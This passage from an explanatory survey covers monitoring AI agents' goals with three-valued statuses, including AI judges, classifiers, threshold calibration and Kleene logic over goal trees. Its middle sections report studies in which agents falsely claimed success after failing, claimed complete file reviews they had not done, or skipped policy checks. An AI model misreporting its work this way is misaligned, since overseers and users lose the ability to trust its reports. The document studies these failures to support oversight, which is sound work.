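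Damera and Baras also tested a working monitor by introducing three faults into a robot's lidar software, one at a time. The monitor reported each fault in its first cycle. When the lidar published its scans under the wrong name, one part of the report listed three broken connections as errors, while another listed the lidar's output on the expected channel as "not yet discovered". These runs show that the comparison with the model catches real differences, but they do not test the three-way rule, which Damera and Baras develop mathematically.

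### When a gap looks like a "no"

Standard monitors for temporal logic treat a fact as false at any step of the trace where it does not appear. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, show how this can go wrong with a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. The monitor can't always distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another.

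In one example, a rover finds cuts at two barrels, detects gamma radiation, and heads back to base. The monitor receives a trace that includes the barrels and the return to base but omits the cuts and the radiation. A standard monitor then reports that the goal "the rover finds a barrel without a cut and continues to the next" is satisfied and that "the rover does not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation" is violated. On the full trace, both goals would still be inconclusive, because both barrels had cuts and there was gamma radiation when the rover turned back.

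Ferrando and Malvone fix this by replacing each fact with two explicit ones, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If the monitor can't tell, the trace contains neither. Each possible continuation of the trace can then satisfy the goal, violate it, or leave it undefined because the necessary information is missing. The monitor's verdict depends on which of these outcomes are still possible:

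| Outcomes still possible | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Satisfied only | Satisfied |
| Violated only | Violated |
| Undefined only | Undefined |
| Satisfied or undefined | Unknown, but the monitor will never see a violation |
| Violated or undefined | Unknown, but the monitor will never see satisfaction |
| All three | Unknown |

Suppose the refund shop loses its payment records for one day. The monitor can still detect a later violation of "the shop never refunds more than the price", but it can never report that the goal is satisfied, because nobody can check the missing day. If the shop instead loses a day of database records, the monitor can still report that "the database eventually holds a refund" is satisfied if later records show one. But it can never report that this goal is violated, because the database might have held a refund on the missing day.

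These verdicts describe what the monitor will be able to see, which may differ from what happened. The shop may never have refunded too much, even though the monitor can't confirm that. The finer verdicts are still useful because an operator can learn from them that waiting for a pass is pointless. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same verdict. They then extend it to a "rational" monitor, which can manage what it sees during the run.

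### What assumptions add

Extra information about the system can settle a goal even when the monitor observes no more of the run. Damera and Baras give an abstract example, which can be illustrated with a robot that needs an image from either of two cameras. If the monitor has neither confirmed nor ruled out that either camera is running, the verdict is UNKNOWN. If a configuration record then establishes that exactly one is running, the verdict becomes PASS even though the monitor can't determine which one, because either can supply the image. Damera and Baras stress that this information must come from independent evidence. The monitor can't assume that a camera is running just because the model requires one.

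In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) builds assumptions about the system into the monitor. The designer supplies the goal and a model of how the system can behave. The monitor keeps only the model's runs that fit the observations and checks whether the goal holds in all, some or none of them. If no run fits, the monitor reports a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", because the system has done something the assumptions exclude.

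Tian illustrates this with a bottling line. Each bottle gets a red ingredient at the first position and a green one at the second, and the goal is that every bottle at the third position contains both. If the red filling fails, a monitor without assumptions can't report the violation until the bottle reaches the third position. Tian's model assumes that ingredients don't appear by themselves and that the belt never stops permanently. With these assumptions, the monitor reports the violation as soon as the bottle leaves the first position. It can also monitor the goal "no filling fault occurs" without a sensor for faults, because it can infer a fault from a missing ingredient.

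Adding assumptions to a model can turn "?" into true or false, but it can't turn true into false or false into true. Tian proves this by comparing a model with a stricter one that allows only some of its runs. But the stricter model can turn any of these verdicts into "out-of-model". New observations can do the same, so a true or false verdict is no longer final. Suppose a monitor's model allows a certain fault at most once, and after the first fault the monitor reports that there will be no more. If a second fault occurs, the monitor must change that verdict to "out-of-model".

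The main danger is that the monitor relies on a false assumption and nothing it observes contradicts it. Suppose the shop's monitor assumes that the phone desk closes a ticket only after reaching the customer. One evening the customer doesn't answer, and a clerk closes the ticket anyway. The monitor sees the same events as in a successful run, so it reports C2 as satisfied. It doesn't report "out-of-model", because the model contains a run that fits everything it saw. Without the assumption, the status would have been "?", which is less useful but correct.

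Contract records raise the same problem. Huang points out that a contract's recorded state matches its actual state only under the assumptions that the records are available and up to date. A phone company may have good reason to make those assumptions, but it should record them with the status so that anyone who later finds a stale record can tell which statuses to recheck.

Monitoring also takes more computation when it relies on assumptions. Tian shows that it is then as hard in general as model checking, and that no algorithm can solve it in every case for systems with infinitely many states. A simple rule about when a desk closes its tickets adds little computation, but a detailed model of a whole company could add a lot.

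### A learned monitor that can report "unknown"

A neural network can learn regularities from past runs. These then act like unstated assumptions, which are harder to check than written ones. Ordinary recurrent neural networks process a run step by step and carry a memory forward. If a sensor fails, such a network may change its verdict from safe to unsafe without any sign that information is missing.

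In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network that becomes a circuit of small logic gates after training. The gates work with three values: −1 for false, 0 for unknown and +1 for true. Every entry in the network's memory starts at 0. If all the gates are of a suitable kind, replacing a known input with 0 can make a verdict unknown but can't reverse it. If, in addition, none of them has a constant output, the circuit gives no verdict when all its inputs and memory entries are unknown.

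These guarantees apply to the whole circuit only if every gate meets the condition. In the trained circuits, 76% to 86% of the gates did, so Damera and colleagues tested how well the intended behaviour held in practice. They used 816 simulated 20-step paths through a maze and six goals with time limits, such as heading towards the target until reaching it. The correct verdict at each step was the one a monitor with the complete path would give.

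Two versions of the circuit were trained, one with labels based on the exact input values and the other with labels based on inputs already rounded to true, false or unknown. The second version was therefore never trained to give a verdict that the rounded inputs could not support. The table gives averages over the six goals. Its last column shows how often a verdict was not reversed when one input became unknown.

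| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Verdicts not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation from the data so far | 38.2% | not reported |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Three-valued circuit, exact labels | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Three-valued circuit, rounded labels | 64.0% | 96.7% |

The circuit with exact labels was about as accurate as the ordinary network and hardly any better at avoiding reversals. The circuit with rounded labels avoided more reversals but gave fewer correct verdicts. In a test on one goal in which all the inputs became unknown, the circuit with rounded labels switched to "unknown" throughout, while the one with exact labels never did. So whether the monitor used its "unknown" value also depended on the training labels.

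Cautious monitors also score higher in the last column, because a change from a definite verdict to "unknown" does not count as a reversal. A circuit that always reported "unknown" would score 100%. All three learned monitors beat the exact calculation by predicting parts of the path that have not yet happened. Since roughly three in ten of their verdicts were wrong, an operator should treat "satisfied" from such a monitor as a forecast and wait for the evidence before recording the goal as met.

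## Status taken from agents' reports, AI judges and classifiers

No program can settle goal D, that every statement the refund agent made to the customer was true. The monitor has the full chat, but a person or a model still has to read and judge it. Three sources are cheap enough to use on every run: the agent's own report, an AI judge, and a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled runs to sort new ones. Researchers mostly test how far to trust these sources by counting how often they are wrong on tasks whose results a program or a person has already checked.

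### What a claim of success is worth

An agent usually ends its run by telling the user what it has done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program then compares the final state of the company's systems with the correct one. The 9,876 runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have newer successors.

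The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A run was a "false success" if the agent claimed that the action was complete, and an "honest failure" if it admitted a problem or handed the customer to a person. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in the shop tasks and 3% in the phone company tasks. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen is a reasoning model, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

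In the phone company tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. This may discourage false claims, but Advani offers that only as a hypothesis, since there was only one such domain and it had just 15 false successes.

A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where coding agents do chores in email, payment and shopping apps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all very old by now. When these agents finish, they write "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This excludes two agent designs that never wrote "fail".

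These percentages are shares of the failed runs, but interpreting a claim of success requires knowing how often such claims are false. If all 8,146 successful customer-service runs also ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. In the app tasks, the agents reported success 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, or 71%. This rate was so high partly because the agents failed about three-quarters of the runs in which they reported a result. All 454 of their reports of failure were correct.

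A monitor can therefore treat an agent's admission that it failed as fairly good evidence for "violated", but if the agent claims it succeeded, the goal should stay "uncertain" until other evidence confirms the claim.

In the customer-service data, a run is labelled a false success if the final state was wrong and the agent's last message sounded confident. The label does not prove that a particular claim in the message was false, because the agent may have made the refund it described and got another part of the task wrong.

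### Work that the agent skipped

Agents can also misreport how much work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks, mostly with 20 runs each. Each task required an agent to review a collection of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted into the models' context windows, so the agents had no technical reason to skip a file.

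A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the omission. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading.

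| Model | Incomplete runs | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75% |
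| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% |

These models are from 2026, so the problem persists in newer models. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. A reader who believes the false claim would therefore rely on a much weaker review.

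The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The monitor does not need the agent's report for a goal such as "the agent reads every file", because the log of tool calls is better evidence. If no line of a file ever reached the agent, the goal is violated. Touching every file is not enough to satisfy the goal, since in 17.8% of the runs that did so, the agent read less than half of the lines. No log can show whether the agent read the files *carefully*, so the monitor has to rely on a judge for that.

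### How well AI judges detect false success

Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five AI judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge reported whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that verdict. Advani converted each answer into a failure score.

The measure of quality was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it is unaffected by the threshold between pass and fail.

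No judge scored above 0.64. Advani tried five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review, and also gave some judges the official task specification, including the list of expected actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 when it could not see the agent's last message, and 0.63 with the specification.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave honest failures a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with confident closing messages. This fits the explanation, but an honest failure is also easier to recognise because the agent admits it. Confident closing messages do not seem to be the whole problem, since removing them improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 0.58 to 0.64. It reached only about 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written to the customer. Judges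 may also struggle to work out from a long log whether each action was the right one.

The best judge had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the app tasks, but this doesn't confirm the result, because every run in that test had failed. Half of the agents had claimed success and half had admitted failure, and the AUROC measured whether the judge gave higher failure scores to the agents that had claimed success. A judge that correctly reported all 200 runs as failures, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, so the test can't show whether judges detect failure.

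### Simple detectors

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on the customer-service runs. Advani's two simple detectors count words and pairs of words in a run, give rare ones more weight, and combine the counts into a score. On tasks outside the training data, they had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. Each takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

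A detector of this kind learns which wording tends to accompany failure in one company's conversations, without checking what happened, so its scores become less useful when the wording changes. When Advani trained the detectors on the airline's conversations and tested them on the shop's, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest detector recovered to 0.79–0.83.

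Advani also reports that if people review the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the detector's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can find only 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. The detector also has the higher AUROC, a measure that does not depend on how common false successes are.

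The detector for the app tasks had an AUROC of 0.95, but it too only separated failed runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from those in which it admitted failure. A monitor can tell these apart directly from the agent's database entry.

### Newer judges with better results

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested newer judges on about 3,700 runs from 14 models on the same benchmark's airline and shop tasks. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the tool calls and the customer's goal, with instructions to put policy and task resolution first. It had an AUROC of 0.73. Of the runs it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all runs.

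The same study shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is given. When a judge saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would feel, its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as chance. Human raters had the same difficulty. Three of them scored 150 conversations for satisfaction, and 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. A shop that monitors refunds by asking whether customers seemed happy therefore learns almost nothing about whether they were refunded.

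The 0.73 does not directly contradict Advani's result, because Bodhwani and colleagues gave their judge an easier task. It had to separate successes from all failures, including the honest ones, rather than find only the failures that look like successes. They conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it sees and not on how capable the model is. That conclusion is too strong, because Advani's judges also saw the tool calls and still did badly.

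A more favourable result comes from agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that they call the Universal Verifier. It works in steps:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did.
2. For each criterion, it picks out the most relevant screenshots.
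3. It scores the criteria from the agent's record of its actions, then again with the screenshots, and compares the two to catch claims that the screenshots contradict.
4. It looks separately for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It decides whether the user's goal was achieved.

The table compares it with two earlier judges on 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. A false pass is a failed run that the judge accepted, and a false fail is a successful run that it rejected.

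| Judge | Model | False passes among failed runs | False fails among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's design for the improvement. The table partly supports this, since the verifier has far fewer false passes than the other judges running on the same model. But changing only the model also cut WebVoyager's false passes by more than half. The verifier's false-pass rate was only 1% on another 140 runs, but its designers had used those runs during development, so the 8% is the better guide.

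The published figures imply that, even with a false positive rate of 8%, more than a third of the runs the verifier passed had failed, according to the human labels. Only about one run in six succeeded, so there were many more failures it could pass by mistake than successes it could pass correctly.

The labels are themselves imperfect. After giving their own verdicts, the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their judgements on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes must be real corrections, but a persuasive explanation could also have led annotators to agree with a mistake. The verifier agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with one another.

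### From a score to three statuses

A judge or classifier usually produces a score, such as its estimated probability that D was met. A single threshold turns every score into a pass or a fail. With two thresholds, the monitor reports "satisfied" if the score is at or above the upper one, "violated" if it is below the lower one, and "uncertain" if it is in between. For an uncertain result, the monitor gives "undecided" as the reason.

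The thresholds should come from labelled runs, because a score of 0.9 from one judge may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another. The procedure is:

1. Collect past runs and have people determine whether the goal was met in each.
2. Run the judge on them and sort them by score.
3. Decide how many "satisfied" statuses may be wrong, say 5%, and choose the lowest upper threshold that stays within that limit.
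4. Do the same for "violated", perhaps with a different limit.
5. Test both thresholds on labelled runs that played no part in choosing them.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled chats for D, and the judge's scores look like this:

| Score | Chats | D met | D not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 178 | 22 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 130 | 50 | 80 |
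| Below 0.20 | 120 | 12 | 108 |

The next table shows three ways to set the thresholds. Precision is the share of chats given a particular status for which that status is correct, and coverage is the share of all chats that get a status other than uncertain.

| Thresholds | Precision of "satisfied" | Precision of "violated" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 90% (675 of 750) | 75% (188 of 250) | 100% |
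| 0.80 and 0.20 | 95% (570 of 600) | 90% (108 of 120) | 72% |
| 0.95 and 0.20 | 98% (392 of 400) | 90% (108 of 120) | 52% |

All three rows use the same judge, so the shop gains precision only by leaving more chats uncertain. The right balance depends on how much mistakes and further checks would cost the shop.

Even with 1,000 labels, the precision is an estimate. In the middle row, 30 of 600 "satisfied" statuses were wrong, and a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 3.5% to 7%. A shop that must keep its true error rate below 5% should set a stricter threshold than one that gives exactly 5% in its sample.

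The thresholds also stop working if the agent gets worse. In the sample, D was met in 737 of 1,000 chats. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.20, the judge gave "satisfied" to 77% of the chats that met D and 11% of those that did not. If an update makes the agent fail half the time, and the judge behaves as before on each kind of chat, about 13% of the judge's "satisfied" statuses will be wrong instead of 5%. The shop therefore needs to keep labelling new chats, especially after it changes the agent.

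With this method, Advani's detector could support "satisfied" and "uncertain" but never "violated", at least for conversations like those it was trained on. Among the 5% of runs with the highest scores, 72% were false successes, so marking them all as violated would be wrong 28% of the time. If the monitor may be wrong in at most 10% of "violated" statuses, those runs should be uncertain. The 80% of runs with the lowest scores contained only 11% of the false successes. If the monitor marked all of these as satisfied, about 1% of those statuses would be wrong, compared with 7% if it accepted every agent's claim of success.

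### A verifier for many written criteria

For a shop with hundreds of written rules, calling a large judge separately for each rule after every message is impractical. Pitis and colleagues built a verifier for this situation. It takes the context (such as the conversation, tool results and instructions), the text to check (such as a reply or a tool call) and a list of criteria written as yes-or-no questions. For each criterion, it returns the probabilities of YES, NO and N/A.

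The model is fast because it processes the context and the text only once and evaluates each criterion as a separate branch. The branches can't influence one another, so adding a criterion doesn't change the verdict on the others. The 4-billion-parameter model checked 1,000 criteria against about 4,000 tokens of text (roughly 3,000 words) in 1.8 seconds on a single high-end chip.

Pitis and colleagues trained the verifier on about 394,000 examples with 321,000 different criteria. Most of the examples come from real conversations with chatbots, for which a language model wrote suitable criteria. Two other models labelled each example, and a third settled their disagreements. In a small audit, these labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 88% of 69 items, so some of the labels used to train the verifier were wrong.

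The verifier's accuracy depends on further training for each task. After that training, it judged 88.8% of criteria correctly in invented conversations about three sets of regulations, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was not trained for the task and had to guess when the benchmark treats a rule as applicable. On conversations from healthcare and payment processing, which added two more sets of rules, the verifier scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%.

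The most informative test used 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits. Versions of the model with further training gave the right verdict on 83% to 87% of the criteria, but they labelled 19% to 26% of the violated criteria as satisfied. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the verifier is suitable for monitoring and for deciding what to escalate, but not for enforcing rules on its own. The chance of at least one error also rises with the number of criteria.

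How people write the criteria also matters. In one experiment, splitting compound rules into separate questions raised the verifier's score for finding conversations with a violation from 0.73 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, based on a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. They asked their AI judge whether an email disclosed any API keys, which are passwords that programs use, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". This gave the judge a fact to look for, so it did not have to decide what counts as sensitive. For D, the shop could ask separately whether the agent stated the correct refund amount, the correct deadline and the correct rule on loyalty points.

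The verifier's N/A can mean "does not apply" or "cannot be determined", depending on the data. In the regulation tests and insurance calls, every correct N/A meant that the rule did not apply. In the set of contracts, all 903 N/A labels meant that the contract did not address the question. An operator who trains the verifier on one kind of data and uses it on the other could easily mistake "cannot be determined" for "does not apply".

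Baek and colleagues used "NA" only when the action covered by a safety rule never took place. They excluded these cases from the safety score but counted them separately, because an agent that often fails before it reaches the risky step would otherwise look safe.

### When the judge is not sure

An AI judge's "I am not sure" is also a model output and can be wrong. The judge may report uncertainty about cases it would have got right, which wastes a reviewer's time, or report confidence about cases it gets wrong, which is worse.

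The insurance calls show the second problem. Most of the verifier's mistaken passes had a confidence of at least 0.9. Of the 50 calls, 37 contained a violation, and the verifier flagged at least one violation in 84.7% of these. Adding human review of the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts raised this figure only to 87.4%. Pitis and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points, and all three versions missed the violations in the same four calls, so comparing the versions would not have revealed them either.

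To calibrate "I am not sure", the shop can run the judge on labelled chats and record how often its definite answers are wrong. The shop should then ask the judge to choose an answer for the chats where it was unsure. If the definite answers are wrong 4% of the time and the forced ones 35% of the time, the judge is reporting doubt about the chats it is more likely to get wrong. If both are wrong 15% of the time, its doubt doesn't help predict errors, and the shop should ignore it and set thresholds on a better score. The judge may also almost never report doubt. Similarly, before the verifier was trained further on the insurance calls, it almost never answered N/A on them, although N/A was correct for a third of the criteria.

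Abstaining can work well when it is based on a measured source of error. Bodhwani and colleagues used judges to choose the better of two agents. When the agents' true success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, the main judge picked the worse one 31% of the time. When the researchers declined to choose between agents whose scores were close enough for the gap to be sampling noise, the error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 14.8%. Averaging four judges did not help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

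### Process and outcome

Sometimes a judge's verdict is hard to interpret because the question mixes two goals. Rosset and colleagues separate the process (how well the agent carried out the task) from the outcome (whether the user got what she wanted). If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, the process can earn full marks even though the outcome is a failure.

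The process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number it could have earned, counting only the criteria that applied. Suppose a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. If the shop has organic blueberries, the criterion about ordinary ones doesn't count toward either number. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

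To score the process fairly, the judge has to assess the agent only on what it could control. The agent loses points for choosing the wrong product, inventing a result or giving up after one attempt, but not for a sold-out product, a closed business or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out). The judge also shouldn't deduct points again for an early mistake at every later step that depends on it.

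Process and outcome success rates can differ a lot. On a benchmark of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' verifier gave an agent based on GPT-5 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome. The process rate is more useful to someone improving the agent, while a customer cares about the outcome rate.

A monitor can handle this by giving process and outcome separate goals, each with its own status. For C1, the refund agent sent the email to the address on file, so the process goal is satisfied, but the email bounced, so the outcome goal is violated. The outcome is violated rather than uncertain, even though the obstacle was outside the agent's control, because the evidence shows that the email never arrived. For C2, the agent asked the phone desk to call, so the process goal is satisfied, but the outcome has not yet been observed. If the monitor reported only "the agent did its part", a reader might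 assume that the customer had heard the news.

An agent can also reach the right outcome while breaching procedure. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark involved a breach, such as a skipped policy check. If the refund agent had paid the right amount without first checking the customer's identity, B would be satisfied and A violated. A judge that looked only at whether the refund arrived would miss the breach.

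## Combining statuses over a hierarchy of goals

The refund run has six goals without subgoals, called leaves (A, B, C1, C2, D and E). A manager may only want to know whether the refund as a whole succeeded. To tell her, the monitor needs a rule for working out a parent goal's status from the statuses of its subgoals.

### Kleene's tables

The standard rule comes from the logician Stephen Kleene, whose "strong" three-valued logic adds "unknown" to true and false. For two subgoals it gives these results, whichever of the two comes first:

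| One subgoal | The other subgoal | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| satisfied | uncertain | uncertain | satisfied |
| satisfied | violated | violated | satisfied |
| uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| uncertain | violated | violated | uncertain |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

You can derive any entry by replacing each uncertain subgoal first with "satisfied" and then with "violated". If the parent has the same status every time, that is the entry, and otherwise the parent is uncertain. For example, an AND with one violated subgoal is violated whatever the status of the other subgoal, while an OR with one violated subgoal has the same status as the other subgoal.

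NOT swaps satisfied and violated, and leaves uncertain unchanged. It is useful for goals about what an agent should avoid. For example, if the monitor establishes that the agent revealed another customer's address, the goal "the agent did not reveal another customer's address" is violated.

A shortcut for any number of subgoals is to represent violated as −1, uncertain as 0 and satisfied as +1. AND then takes the minimum, OR takes the maximum, and NOT reverses the sign. The numbers only record an order, so 0 doesn't mean a goal is half met. Labels that do measure how fully a goal is met need their own rules.

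### The refund tree

The table shows the refund on the first evening and in two possible futures. In the first future, the shop gets the phone desk's records, which show that nobody answered. In the second, the customer answered, the agent's statement about loyalty points was true, and the money arrives on time.

| Goal | First evening | Nobody answered | Everything else went well |
|---|---|---|---|
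| A: identity check | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| B: correct refund in the database | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| C1: email | violated | violated | violated |
| C2: phone call | uncertain | violated | satisfied |
| C: C1 OR C2 | uncertain | violated | satisfied |
| D: true statements | uncertain | uncertain | satisfied |
| E: money in the bank | uncertain | uncertain | satisfied |
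| Root: A AND B AND C AND D AND E | uncertain | violated | satisfied |

On the first evening, C is max(−1, 0) = 0 and the root is min(1, 1, 0, 0, 0) = 0, so both are uncertain.

If nobody answered the phone, C is violated, so the root is violated too, even if D and E are still uncertain. Showing that the root is satisfied takes much more evidence, because the monitor has to establish A, B, D, E and at least one of C1 and C2.

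A parent with many required subgoals is therefore hard to confirm. Suppose a goal has 20 required subgoals, the agent meets all of them, and the monitor can confirm each one 95% of the time. If the gaps in its evidence are independent, it can confirm the parent in only about 36% of runs. An OR goal with many alternatives is instead hard to refute, because the monitor has to rule out all of them, though one satisfied alternative is enough to confirm it.

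The remaining leaves matter even after the root is settled. If C is violated, the customer still wants her money, so the monitor should keep checking E.

When the parent is uncertain, its record should list the leaves that make it uncertain and the reason for each. On the first evening these are C2 (unobserved), D (undecided) and E (pending). The list should leave out any uncertain leaf that can no longer affect the parent. If the email had arrived, C would be satisfied, and nobody would need the phone desk's records to determine the root's status.

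### Why a settled parent stays settled

Damera and colleagues, whose learned monitor uses Kleene's logic, distinguish two ways of ordering the three values. The first runs from violated through uncertain to satisfied, and is the order used to take the minimum and maximum. The second ranks the values by how much information they carry. Uncertain is at the bottom, and satisfied and violated are both above it. Neither is ranked above the other because each is a complete answer.

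A rule for combining statuses is "information-monotone" if learning more about the subgoals can settle an uncertain parent but can never change a settled one. Kleene's AND, OR and NOT have this property. They give a settled result only when every way of resolving the uncertain inputs leads to it, so resolving one of them can't change the result. The same holds at every level up to the root.

Most other rules are not information-monotone. A table for two three-valued inputs has nine entries with three options each, which makes 19,683 possible tables, and Damera and colleagues count only 197 that are information-monotone. Even a rule that sounds sensible can easily fall outside the 197. For example, an AND that counts uncertain subgoals as violated makes the refund's root violated on the first evening, and the root may then become satisfied a few days later, although the agent did nothing wrong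 in between.

The guarantee covers only evidence that the monitor adds. If somebody withdraws or corrects evidence, a settled parent can change. For example, the database row that settled B might turn out to belong to a different order. B then goes back to uncertain, and a root that was satisfied does too. Changing the goal has a similar effect. If the money arrived on day four and the shop then shortens the deadline from five days to three, E goes from satisfied to violated on the same evidence.

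The monitor should therefore keep the evidence for each leaf and the version of the goal tree it used, and recalculate every parent after a correction. It should also record whether the facts changed or only the judgement of them. XCCDF, NIST's format for security checklists, distinguishes the two. The result "fixed" means a system failed a rule and somebody then repaired the system. An "override" means an auditor changed the result. It must include the old and new results, the time, the person responsible and the reason. In the standard's own example, an auditor changes a fail to a pass because the system protected a setting more strictly than the check had allowed for.

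The same distinction matters for agents. An agent still made a mistake if a clerk had to correct a wrong refund the next morning, but it may have made none if the monitor read the wrong row.

### Where the tables lose information

Suppose the shop must send business customers one set of terms and private customers another. The agent can't tell which kind of customer it is dealing with, so it sends both sets. The monitor can't tell either. Let p be "she is a business customer", q "the agent sent the business terms" and r "the agent sent the private terms". The goal is:

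(p AND q) OR (NOT p AND r)

Here p is uncertain, while q and r are satisfied. Kleene's tables make each half uncertain, and therefore the whole goal uncertain. But the goal is met either way, because the first half holds if she is a business customer and the second half holds if she isn't.

The tables miss this because they reduce each half to a single status before combining them. When the monitor evaluates the OR, it has two uncertain halves and no record that both depend on p.

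The alternative is to evaluate the whole goal for every way of resolving its uncertain leaves. The goal is satisfied if it holds in all of these cases, violated if it holds in none, and uncertain otherwise. Philosophers call this method supervaluation, and a closely related method in model checking is called thorough semantics.

Bauer and colleagues' rule for unfinished runs works the same way, with continuations of the run in place of leaves. One monitor for a whole goal can therefore settle it earlier than separate monitors for its parts. For example, a single monitor for "The database eventually holds a refund, or it never does" returns true from the start. If each half has its own monitor, both halves stay uncertain until a refund appears, and so does the whole goal when Kleene's OR combines them.

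The drawback is the amount of computation. With n uncertain leaves there are 2ⁿ cases, about a million for 20 leaves and a billion for 30, whereas Kleene's tables need only one pass through the tree. Good algorithms often avoid going through every case. But the general problem includes checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables, and no known method does that quickly every time.

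For many goal trees, the tables give the same answer as the full check. This is true whenever no leaf appears both plainly and under a NOT and the leaves can vary independently, as in the refund tree. Each uncertain leaf in such a tree has one value that helps the goal and one that hurts it, so there is a single best case and a single worst case. If the goal holds in the worst case, it holds in every case, and if it fails in the best case, it fails in every case.

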